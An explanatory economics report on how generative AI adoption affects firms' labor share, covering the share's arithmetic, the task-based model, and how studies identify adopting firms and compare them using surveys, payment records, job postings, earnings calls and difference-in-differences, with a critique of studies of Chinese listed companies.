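# Labor share in firms that adopted generative AI: the evidence since 2022

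## What the labor share is and how adopting AI can change it

The labor share is the part of the income a firm, industry or country produces that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. For much of the twentieth century economists thought the share was nearly constant, and in 1939 John Maynard Keynes called its stability one of the best-established facts in economic statistics. In the United States it then drifted down, and it fell faster after 2000. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

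Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or other content on request. They came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Because these systems can do some of the work that firms pay people to do, economists want to know who receives the gain when a firm adopts them, and they usually measure this with the labor share. Because the labor share is a ratio, a fall can be hard to interpret. Workers may have lost jobs or pay, their pay may have risen more slowly than the firm's income, or the firm may have changed its suppliers without any effect on its staff.

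### Wage bill and value added

The labor share is a firm's wage bill divided by its value added. The wage bill is everything the firm pays its employees, including benefits, and equals average pay times the number of employees. Value added is the firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys from others. A bakery that sells bread for 300 and spends 200 on flour, power and deliveries has value added of 100. Economists prefer to divide by value added rather than sales because sales also include the value of other firms' work, such as milling the flour and delivering it.

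National statisticians start from the same ratio but have to decide how to treat the self-employed, whose income mixes a return on their work with a return on their equipment and savings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* explains that the agency assumes a self-employed person earns the same per hour as the average employee. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the measured decline in the US labor share to this assumption. The agency also uses gross value added, which does not subtract the wear on equipment. Some researchers subtract it because they do not count money spent replacing worn-out machines as anyone's income.

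The labor share doesn't measure pay gaps between workers. A chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage both count in the numerator, so a firm could raise executive pay and cut cleaners' wages by the same amount without changing the total.

### The arithmetic of a change

For small changes, a simple identity holds:

Percentage change in labor share ≈ change in average pay + change in headcount − change in value added (all in percent)

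Take a firm with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60, and so a labor share of 60%. It adopts an AI tool and its value added rises 4%, to 104. It raises pay by 1% and keeps the same number of employees, so the wage bill goes to 60.6. The identity gives 1 + 0 − 4, a fall of 3%. The exact figure is 60.6 divided by 104, or 58.3%. (The drop from 60% to 58.3% is 1.7 percentage points, or about 2.9% of the original share, and it is easy to mix the two up.)

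Every employee of this firm earns more than before, but the labor share is lower. Of the 4 in new value added, employees received 0.6, and the remaining 3.4 went to the owners and others with a claim on the firm's income. The firm would have had to raise pay by 4% to keep the share at 60%. Pass-through is the part of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. Here pay rose a quarter as fast as value added per worker.

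Job cuts can produce almost the same labor share. If value added and average pay stay the same and the firm cuts headcount by 3%, the share falls to 58.2%. Someone who sees only the labor share cannot tell a firm that gave everyone a small raise from one that cut 3% of its staff. Interpreting a change in the share therefore requires studies of pay, headcount and output.

Prices also affect the labor share, because pay and value added are both measured in money. Suppose the tool lets the same staff produce 4% more, but competitors have the same tool and prices fall by about 4%. If the firm buys no more from suppliers than before, value added stays near 100 and customers get the gain through lower prices. With pay unchanged, the labor share stays near 60%. A rise in output per hour, which many experiments with AI tools measure, therefore does not necessarily raise value added.

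### Why the denominator matters

Value added leaves out whatever a firm buys from others, so the labor share depends on which workers are employees and which are suppliers. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60, spends 10 on freelance writing and translation. It stops hiring freelancers and pays 1 in AI fees instead, while its sales stay the same. Its purchases fall by 9, so value added rises to 109 and the labor share drops from 60% to 55%, even though no employee has lost a job or any pay.

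If the firm instead keeps the freelancers and uses the same AI service to replace employees paid a total of 10, its wage bill falls to 50. Value added falls to 99 because the AI fee is a new purchase, so the labor share falls to 50.5%.

| What the firm does | Wage bill | Value added | Left after pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60.0% |
| Replaces 10 of freelance work with 1 of AI fees | 60 | 109 | 49 | 55.0% |
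| Replaces 10 of its own payroll with 1 of AI fees | 50 | 99 | 49 | 50.5% |
| Moves 10 of its own payroll to an outside contractor | 50 | 90 | 40 | 55.6% |

Whether the firm drops freelancers or employees, it keeps 9 more than before and the people who did the work receive 10 less. But its labor share falls nearly twice as far when it drops employees, so the ratio understates what freelancers lose. If we assume that the freelancers buy nothing from others and find no other clients, and add their income to both the numerator and the denominator, the combined share falls from 63.6% to 55%.

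The contractor in the last row of the table shows the opposite problem. The firm's labor share falls by more than 4 points, although the same people may be doing the same work for the same pay under a different employer. *Outsourcing, Markups and the Labor Share* (Giannoni and Mertens, 2019) found that such outsourcing was an important reason for falling labor shares within US industries. It mattered little nationally, because the income reappeared in the firms that supplied the labor. A study that compares firms or industries can therefore find a decline that doesn't appear in the national total.

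Firms do replace freelancers with AI in practice. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), by Ryan Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp, tracked spending by thousands of businesses on Ramp's platform from 2021 to 2025. The share of their spending that went to online labor marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to AI model providers rose from zero to 2.85%, according to a summary of the study on the blog beSpacific. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar less spent on freelancers came with about 3 cents more spent on AI, compared with 30 cents in a middle group.

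At those ratios, the AI fee in the worked example would be between 0.3 and 3 for every 10 of freelance work, and the labor share would be between 54.7% and 56.1%. The real effect would be much smaller, since few firms spend a tenth of their value added on freelancers. Spending records also cannot show that AI did the work the freelancers used to do. Some of these firms may have given that work to employees or stopped ordering it.

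National figures can fail to reflect the same shift for a different reason. US statisticians count the self-employed as earning the average employee's hourly pay, so if freelancers' rates fell but their hours stayed the same, measured labor compensation would not change.

### How statisticians count spending on AI

The example treated AI fees as a purchase from a supplier, like electricity, which is often right. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives an example of this kind. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. The fee is an intermediate input, so the company's value added is $75. It pays its employees $55, so its labor share is 73%.

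If the company had bought a tool to keep for years, statisticians would have recorded the $25 as investment. Value added would then be the full $100 and the labor share 55%, with the same programmers on the same pay. Subtracting depreciation from value added would close some of the gap between the two labor shares as the tool aged. A firm's labor share can therefore rise just because it switches from buying software to renting it.

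Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise describe paid AI use as an intermediate input. But firms also build things around the models they rent. The think tank Brookings argues in *Counting AI* that national accounts often record this work, such as curating proprietary datasets for the models, as an ordinary running cost when it is really investment. Suppose employees of the 60% firm spend part of the year building a dataset worth 5. If the accounts leave it out, value added is 100. If they include it, value added is 105 and the labor share is 57.1%. Missing investment of this kind makes the labor share look higher than it is.

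### Change within firms and shifts between them

The labor share of an industry can fall while the share of every firm in it stays the same. Suppose a law firm and a software publisher each have value added of 100. The law firm pays 70% of it to its employees and the software publisher 40%, so their combined share is 55%. The software publisher then grows by half, hiring in proportion. Total value added is now 250, total wages are 130, and the combined share is 52%.

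Nobody has taken a pay cut here. Total pay has risen from 110 to 130, and the fall of 3 points comes entirely from the greater weight of the software publisher. Giannoni and Mertens use a standard formula to separate the two kinds of change:

Change in total share = Σ (firm's share − total share) × change in the firm's weight + Σ firm's weight × change in the firm's share

A firm's weight is its share of total value added. Levels are averages of the before and after values. In the example, the law firm's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the software publisher's rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The law firm contributes (0.70 − 0.535) × (−0.1), or −1.65 points, and the software publisher contributes (0.40 − 0.535) × 0.1, or −1.35 points. The within-firm terms are zero.

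Shifts between firms accounted for much of the decline in the labor share before generative AI. Giannoni and Mertens cite an analysis of US factories by Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent, who attributed a third of the fall in manufacturing's labor share to production moving from high-share to low-share plants, and half to plants that grew very fast while their own share fell. David Autor and colleagues reached similar conclusions for other industries and countries, and stressed the rise of large "superstar" firms that need relatively little labor.

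Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't can detect a change in the adopters' own labor shares. But if adopters already had low labor shares and AI helps them win customers from other firms, the industry's labor share will fall even though the comparison may find no effect. Industry data would show the fall, but those data alone could not show whether labor shares fell within firms or sales shifted between them.

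### Tasks, automation and new work

The identity holds whatever causes the labor share to change. To explain the causes, most research on AI and jobs starts from the task-based model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) applied to the US labor market in *Automation and New Tasks*. The model treats production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, sewing, bookkeeping and selling. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task, and firms assign it to whichever is cheaper.

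In the model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows along it. Capital does the tasks up to a point I and people do the rest. Automation moves I up the line. New kinds of work for people move N up, and the oldest tasks drop off the other end. In the simplest version, where each task takes a fixed part of total spending, the labor share is N − I, which is 0.60 for the firm in the earlier examples.

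Suppose AI takes over tasks worth 5 of those 60 points. The labor share falls to 55%, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss of work to capital the displacement effect. Automation also saves money, which raises value added and with it the demand for people in the tasks they still do. This productivity effect can raise the wage bill, but it leaves the labor share at 55%. The wage bill equals value added times the labor share, so if value added rises 4%, from 100 to 104, the wage bill falls from 60 to 57.2. If value added rises 12%, the wage bill grows to 61.6. Workers as a group earn more than before only if value added rises by more than about 9%.

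Mediocre technologies, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", are the most likely to hurt workers. They cost only slightly less than the people they replace, so the productivity effect is too small to make up for the displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo give automated customer service as an example. The saving also depends on what the replaced workers earned, so automation is better for total labor demand where wages are high and labor is scarce than where labor is cheap.

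New tasks, by contrast, always raise the labor share, because they bring people back into production. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. The mechanization of American farming shows the effects of both automation and new tasks. The labor share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as horse-drawn reapers replaced farm workers. Meanwhile, the share in industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories and offices created new jobs. Income also moved from farming into industry, and total demand for labor rose.

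Many generative AI tools take no task away from people and instead help them do their existing tasks faster. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, give the case of an accountant with better software, who does the same work in less time. The model gives a different answer here, which takes the full formula for the labor share:

Labor share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × ((A<sub>L</sub>/W) × (R/A<sub>K</sub>))<sup>1 − σ</sup>)

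Γ is labor's part of the tasks, W is the wage, R is the cost of using capital, and A<sub>L</sub> and A<sub>K</sub> are the productivity of labor and capital in the tasks they do. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily production can shift between labor and capital when their relative cost changes. When σ = 1, the cost term drops out and the labor share depends only on the division of tasks.

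Acemoglu and Restrepo use σ = 0.8 for industries and cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for individual firms. Suppose Γ is 0.6, labor and capital initially cost the same after adjusting for productivity, and a tool makes workers 10% more productive without a raise. The labor share then falls from 60% to 59.5% at σ = 0.8, and to 58.6% at σ = 0.4. A 10% raise would cancel the fall. Both drops are small compared with the 5 points lost to displacement, but the drop at the firm-level σ of 0.4 is large enough to matter in a study of adopters. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that some estimates put σ above 1, in which case the same tool would raise the labor share.

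Acemoglu and Restrepo split up the growth of the US wage bill per head to see how these forces balanced in the past. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.7% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.35%, while productivity growth also slowed.

However, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from declines in an industry's labor share that changes in wages and capital costs could not explain, rather than observing machines take over tasks. That inference requires competitive markets, in which no firm can hold its prices far above its costs. If firms gain that power, their labor shares fall even without automation, and the method counts the fall as displacement. It would also count the contracting out that Giannoni and Mertens documented as displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo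 checked their estimates against separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries, which makes the general pattern more credible than the exact split.

In its basic form, the model also leaves out unemployment, because it compares the economy before and after a change and assumes displaced workers move straight into other jobs. The number of tasks AI takes over also doesn't determine how pay changes in the jobs that remain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, drawing on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, explain that pay tends to rise if AI takes over the easy parts of a job, because the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people qualify. If AI takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and its pay premium shrinks.

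There is little evidence so far that generative AI has changed which tasks workers do. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that workers who used AI were more likely to report that technology had removed some of their tasks or added new ones. The link with lost tasks disappeared in comparisons of people in the same occupation, and the link with new tasks weakened considerably in comparisons of people in the same country. The remaining average effect was too small to detect. The study surveyed people in work, so it would miss anyone whose whole job had disappeared. One explanation it offers is that firms have so far fitted AI into existing jobs. If so, the task model implies little displacement at this stage, and the labor share in those workplaces depends mainly on whether pay keeps up with any output gains from AI.

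## How studies identify adopting firms and what they compare them with

To find out whether AI changes a firm's pay, headcount or value added, researchers have to know which firms use it. Payroll and tax records do not show this, so researchers rely on surveys of employers, payment records, job advertisements, statements to investors and workers' own reports. Results differ widely between these sources, with published US adoption rates for late 2025 ranging from 18% to 78%. Researchers also have to choose firms to compare the adopters with, and a poor choice can lead them to attribute to AI a difference it did not cause.

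### What employers report

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, each every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to January 2026, it added detailed questions about AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. When they weighted firms by number of employees, the rate was 32%, because large firms were more likely to use AI. The weighted figure is the share of employees who worked at firms that used AI, not the share who used it themselves.

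Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to augment tasks, helping employees with work they still did. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026) reports that about one in four replaced some worker tasks, and most of those replaced only a few. Just 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their headcount. A firm that cut one job counts the same in that figure as a firm that cut thousands. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cuts.

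The US Census Bureau's survey has limits for research on the labor share. Roughly 117,000 businesses responded, about 10% of those surveyed. The bureau asks whether employment went up or down but not by how much, and Jarmin, who works there, cautioned that it is hard to tell from such answers whether AI caused any change. The adoption rate has since risen only a little, to 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%.

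### Why other surveys give higher rates

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with two others from November 2025. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives, whose answers implied that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models.

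Allen attributes the gap mainly to the unit of analysis. Fewer than 1% of US firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers and use AI the most. A survey that counts every firm equally will therefore give a much lower rate than one that counts workers. But the unit of analysis can't explain the whole gap, because the Census rate is 32% after weighting by employment, still less than half the Atlanta figure.

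Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to any business function, and the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. Part of the increase between the old and new figures therefore comes from the new question. Allen suspects that businesses still take the Census question to mean substantial use, and so answer no if a manager only uses a chatbot to draft emails.

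Survey results may also depend on who answers. Around 10% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Executives have a better overview, but they may feel pressure to present their firm as efficient and up to date. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of their firms had already invested in AI. Investing in AI is a looser test than the Census Bureau's, which asks whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks.

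### Payments, job advertisements and earnings calls

Spending records can identify adopters without relying on what people say about their AI use. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked the payments of 21,559 firms on Ramp to employment records that the data company Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. They count a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it pays AI vendors at least $100. The payments give an adoption date and an amount spent, and the three-month requirement excludes one-off experiments.

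The Ramp measure misses free accounts, AI features inside software the firm already buys, and payments that don't go through Ramp. Its threshold also ignores firm size. A firm of 1,000 people with five $20-a-month subscriptions counts as an adopter, but a firm of 10 people with four doesn't. Kharazian and colleagues therefore also divide spending by headcount. The top third of adopters by this measure averaged $33.67 per employee a month, and the rest averaged $2.78. Ramp's customers are also not typical of US businesses and probably lean toward technology and office work.

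Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified adopters by looking for firms that advertised for staff to build generative AI into their work. They searched 199 million US job postings for words such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to separate integration jobs from passing mentions. This left about 132,000 postings from 10,433 firms. Those firms were 3.7% of the sample but employed 16% of its workers.

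A firm that hires an integrator is very likely to be using AI seriously. But this method misses what Hosseini and Lichtinger call "silent" adoption, where employees use AI tools that the firm has made no effort to integrate. It would also miss a firm that trains its existing staff to do the integration. A looser version counts any firm with at least one job posting that mentions AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of such firms rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% at the end of 2025. Because the 2018 figure predates ChatGPT, this measure covers AI in general, not only generative AI.

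*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) identifies adopters from transcripts of 340,361 quarterly earnings calls, in which listed companies around the world discuss their results with investors. A language model classified each mention of AI by whether it described something the company was actually doing. For example, a freight company's statement that it had deployed AI models to route its trucks counted, but a remark that AI was "top of mind for everyone" did not. A company qualified as an adopter if it made statements that counted in two consecutive quarters. The model's classifications matched those of human readers on 87% of a sample of 500 sentences.

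Even a perfect classifier would only measure what executives choose to tell investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity on US earnings calls were about future gains. Rice and Guerrini exclude plans more than three months away, which partly addresses this. A reviewer at Brookings raised the concern that a chief executive would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. The measure covers products as well as internal use, so a company that sells AI features can qualify as an adopter without changing how its own employees work.

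### What workers report

Surveys of workers can find AI use that employers don't know about. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. At workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote AI chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. At workplaces that encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one.

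A study that treated the first group of workplaces as firms without AI would therefore be badly wrong. But workers may not notice AI that runs inside a billing or scheduling system. The Danish survey also covered only 11 occupations, all chosen because chatbots could do some of their tasks faster, so its adoption rates don't describe the whole workforce.

| Measure | What counts as adoption | Share that qualifies | What it can miss |
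|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey (Bonney and colleagues) | AI in any business function | 18% of US firms | Use the respondent doesn't know about |
| Payments (Kharazian and colleagues) | $100 a month to AI vendors for three months | 26% of a sample of Ramp customers | Free tools and AI inside other software |
| Job advertisements (Hosseini and Lichtinger) | One posting for a generative AI integrator | 3.7% of US firms in the sample | Firms that buy tools without hiring for them |
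| Earnings calls (Rice and Guerrini) | Statements about the firm's own AI in two consecutive quarters | 21% of listed firms in the sample | Unlisted firms and those that don't discuss AI |
| Workers' reports (Humlum and Vestergaard) | Worker has used a chatbot at work | 40% to 93% of workers, depending on the employer's support | AI that workers don't notice |

### Adoption and exposure

Many studies use exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, instead of observing adoption. Researchers usually estimate exposure by having people or a language model rate the tasks in a standard US list of occupations. They can then calculate a score for any firm whose mix of occupations they know, whether or not the firm has used AI.

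Two hypothetical law firms each have 20 lawyers and the same mix of contracts and litigation. One buys an AI research tool, and the other bans AI because its partners worry about client confidentiality. Humlum and Vestergaard class legal work as highly exposed to AI, so both firms get the same high exposure score. If both then lose staff because fewer companies are merging, a study based on exposure could attribute the loss to AI, but a study comparing adopters with non-adopters would find no difference between them.

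A firm that bans generative AI is hard to classify even for a study of adoption, because some of its lawyers may well be using a chatbot on their own. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals in which nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work, but most firms had no formal AI policy or training. Among the largest law firms, there may be no non-adopters left to compare with adopters. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology in a Bloomberg Law survey used legal AI tools in 2025.

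Measuring exposure to AI is still useful because AI can affect a firm that doesn't use it. If clients start drafting simple contracts with a chatbot, a law firm that bans AI loses business too. A study of adoption would put that firm in the comparison group, while a study of exposure would count its losses as an effect of AI. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, uses exposure to test whether postings fell more for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

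The exposure scores are uncertain. Kharazian and colleagues cite an analysis of seven exposure measures in which computer programmers ranked in the 99th percentile on one and the 88th on another. They also cite research on conversations with Anthropic's Claude that found meaningful use for only 33% of computing and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory help with 94%.

### Difference-in-differences

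Once researchers have identified the adopters, most of them use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. For example, if annual headcount growth slowed from 8% before adoption to 5% afterward at adopting firms, and from 4% to 3% at other firms over the same period, the estimated effect of adoption would be a slowdown of 2 percentage points (3 minus 1).

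Estimate = (5 − 8) − (3 − 4) = −2 percentage points

Simpler comparisons are misleading here. Adopters' growth fell by 3 points, but part of that drop was a slowdown that other firms also had. After adoption, adopters grew 2 points faster than other firms, but before adoption they had grown 4 points faster.

The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' growth would have fallen by 1 point, as it did at other firms, to 7%. By this estimate, an adopter with 1,000 employees added 50 jobs in a year when it would otherwise have added 70. Economists call the assumption parallel trends, and nobody can check it directly because nobody can observe the same firms in the same years without AI.

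### Adopters that were already growing faster

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms before they adopt it. In the Ramp data, the typical adopter's headcount had grown 6.0% in the year before adoption, against 1.6% for firms that never adopted. A third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of the others. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, adopters had 546 employees on average, and other firms had 108.

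A constant gap in growth rates doesn't bias the example above, which measures changes in growth, but it seriously biases comparisons of headcount. If two firms start with 100 employees each and grow at 6% and 1.6% a year, they will have 112 and 103 after two years. A study that ignored the existing gap in growth rates would wrongly attribute the difference of 9 employees to AI. Fast growth also tends to fade, so if 8% was an unusually good year for the adopters, some of the drop to 5% would have happened anyway.

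One remedy is matching, in which researchers pair each adopter with a similar firm that did not adopt. Rice and Guerrini used each company's size, profit margins, debt and growth over the previous eight quarters to estimate how likely it was to adopt AI. They then paired each adopter with the non-adopter in the same sector whose likelihood was closest. This reduced the gap in log employment between the groups from half a standard deviation to a hundredth of one, but only 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters were matched. Matching also accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that a company may have planned a restructuring at the same time as it began talking about AI, and the plan would not appear on its balance sheet.

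Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters with firms that adopted later, using only the months before those later firms adopted. A company that started paying for AI in early 2024 is probably more like one that started in 2025 than one that never did. In their data, headcounts at earlier and later adopters moved closely together in the year before adoption, which was not true of adopters and firms that never adopted.

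Comparing early adopters with later ones can mislead because firms choose when to adopt. A firm that wins a large contract may hire people and buy AI subscriptions in the same month, and the hiring will look like a result of the AI. Later adopters also leave the comparison group once they adopt, so estimates for two years after adoption use far fewer firms than estimates for the first months.

When firms adopt at different times, the traditional regression can compare late adopters with firms that adopted earlier. If the effect of AI grows over time, the early adopters are still changing because of it, and the estimate can be too small or even have the wrong sign. Kharazian and colleagues use newer methods that avoid this problem, as do Rice and Guerrini.

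### Testing for pre-trends

A pre-trend is a difference in growth between the two groups that existed before adoption. Suppose the adopters in the example had grown by 10%, 9% and 8% in the three years before they adopted AI, while other firms grew by 4% each year. The adopters' growth was already slowing by a point a year. If that had continued, about half of the estimated effect of −2 points would have happened without AI.

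To test whether adopting firms and comparison firms were on the same path before adoption, researchers estimate the gap between them in each earlier period. If they were, the gaps should be close to zero. Rice and Guerrini found this for employment growth in the five quarters they tested, and differences as large as theirs would arise by chance nearly half the time (p = 0.475). Kharazian and colleagues tested total headcount over 11 months. They found no significant gaps for firms that spent little on AI per employee, but significant gaps in three months for those that spent the most. Chance alone would produce a significant gap in about one month in 20, so their estimates for heavy spenders need more caution.

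Whether other firms are a suitable comparison for adopters can depend on the outcome, even within one study. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015, so a simple comparison of senior staff would be biased.

A comparison can pass a pre-trend test and still be unsound. In a small sample, a real pre-trend can be too noisy to detect. The test also detects only differences that began before adoption, so it would miss the effect of a large contract that a firm won in the same month it bought an AI subscription.

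### Comparison firms that AI also affects

The comparison firms may also be using AI. Suppose AI lowers growth by 3 points at any firm that uses it, nothing else changes, and a third of the comparison firms use it without disclosing it. Average growth in the comparison group then falls by 1 point, from 4% to 3%, while the adopters' growth falls from 8% to 5%. These are the numbers in the earlier example, but the true effect is −3 points, not the estimated −2. Hidden use usually pulls estimates toward zero in this way, but it could have a different effect if employees' own use of chatbots affects hiring differently from a planned rollout, as Hosseini and Lichtinger point out.

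Adopters can also take customers from the comparison firms. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson raised this problem with the Ramp study, according to Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026). If adopters grow at the expense of other firms, their employment can rise while employment in exposed occupations falls across the economy. Difference-in-differences would then count the comparison firms' losses as part of the adopters' advantage. The method also misses any effect that AI has on both groups equally, for example through lower prices or wages, because it measures only the gap between them.

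### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Many technology and professional firms hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply in the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The same kinds of firms went on to adopt AI. More than half of Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of other firms. If such firms cut back after the boom, the cutback can look like an effect of AI in a comparison that starts in late 2022.

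Job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT was available, according to work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet cited in a Brookings review. They argued that rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) linked job postings to the Census Bureau's AI survey and found no sign that AI had caused the general slowdown in postings after the pandemic, but it did not examine individual occupations.

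Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to rule out this explanation. They let junior and senior employment follow separate paths in each industry, so that a slump in junior hiring across the software industry would not count as an effect of AI. They also tested whether junior employment at adopters reacted differently to unexpected interest-rate changes, and found no evidence that it did.

They then measured the gap between junior and senior staff within each firm and compared it between adopters and other firms. Anything that affects a firm's junior and senior staff equally, such as a lost client or a fall in its share price, cancels out. But a firm that had hired too many juniors in 2021 would later cut back on juniors in particular. If adopters did this more than other firms in their industry, the cuts would still show up as an effect of AI.

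## Productivity, payroll and labor share in adopting firms

As of December 2026, no known study has used firms' own accounts to measure how adopting generative AI affects their labor share. This would require payroll and value added for each adopting firm before and after adoption, and the same figures for similar firms that didn't adopt.

Several studies come close to measuring how generative AI has affected the labor share in firms that adopted it. Research on Chinese listed companies measures the labor share, but nearly all of its data predate ChatGPT. Studies of European firms and of listed companies worldwide measure output and jobs but not the labor share. A survey of American executives covers pay, headcount and revenue, but relies on the executives' estimates of what AI changed.

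### Chinese listed companies

Chinese listed companies report the cash they pay to and for their employees, so researchers can calculate a labor share from their accounts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, Zhu, Chen and Zhang calculated it for companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2008 to 2022. They concluded that AI raises the labor share.

The study measured a company's use of AI by counting AI terms in the management discussion section of its annual report. The 221 terms come from a classification by China's patent office and include machine learning and face recognition, but also graphics chips, virtual reality and quantum mechanics. The list doesn't include large language models, and ChatGPT appeared only a month before the data end. The count also mixes companies that use AI with companies that sell it, so a maker of face-recognition cameras would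 score highly even if its own staff never used AI.

The abstract links a 10-percentage-point rise in AI intensity to a 2.3-point gain in the labor share, about 17% of the sample average. That average is only 13.2%, because Zhu and colleagues divide pay by revenue and not by value added. The 2.3 points also depend on a misreading of the scale. Their estimate is:

Change in labor share of revenue = 0.0023 × change in ln(1 + number of AI terms)

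Zhu and colleagues multiplied 0.0023 by 10 to get 2.3 percentage points. But on a logarithmic scale, an increase of 10 means about 22,000 times as many terms. The highest value in their data is 4.53, which corresponds to about 92 terms in a report. The table shows what the estimate implies for more realistic changes, and includes a second version in which they divided pay by value added.

| Change in AI terms (plus one) | Labor share of revenue | Labor share of value added |
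|---|---|---|
| 10% more | +0.02 points | +0.04 points |
| Twice as many | +0.16 points | +0.26 points |
| One standard deviation | +0.28 points | +0.46 points |
| From none to the highest in the sample | +1.04 points | +1.72 points |

The effect is small. A company that doubled its AI terms would raise the share of revenue it pays out from 13.2% to about 13.4%.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the gain. The coefficient is 0.0166 with no other variables in the regression, but falls to 0.0023 once Zhu and colleagues add controls and compare each company with itself over time. Most of the raw link therefore reflects lasting differences between companies. The coefficient drops again, to 0.0016, when they leave out software and IT service companies.

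To test for causation, Zhu and colleagues used instruments, variables that affect a company's AI use but should not affect its labor share in any other way. One was the average AI use of other companies in the same industry and province. The other combined the number of AI companies in China with whether the company's city had been opened as a treaty port in the 19th century. The coefficient, 0.0262, is 11 times the main estimate and only weakly significant. It implies that going from no AI terms to the highest count would raise the labor share by about 12 percentage points, which is hard to believe because the average share is only slightly larger than that. The first instrument is also doubtful, because neighboring companies in the same industry compete for the same engineers. If they adopt AI and bid up engineers' pay, the company's labor share can rise even if it uses no AI.

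A further test used the "Made in China 2025" industrial policy. After 2015, the labor share rose 0.7 points more in the ten industries the policy favored than in others. But the policy supported these industries in many ways, so the test cannot isolate the effect of AI.

A second study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share* (2025), by researchers at Guangzhou University, also found a positive link between AI and labor share at Chinese listed companies. It uses 31,467 observations from 2012 to 2022 and again measures labor share as pay divided by revenue, which averages 14.4%. Its main measure of AI is the number of patents whose abstracts contain AI terms, with word counts from annual reports as a check. Patents show which companies invent AI, so a retailer that buys a forecasting system would count as having none.

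The Guangzhou researchers control for year, industry and province but not for each company's lasting characteristics. That is a serious weakness, since Zhu and colleagues' estimate shrank so much once they compared each company with itself over time. A company with many engineers will tend to have both more AI patents and a higher labor share, even if neither causes the other.

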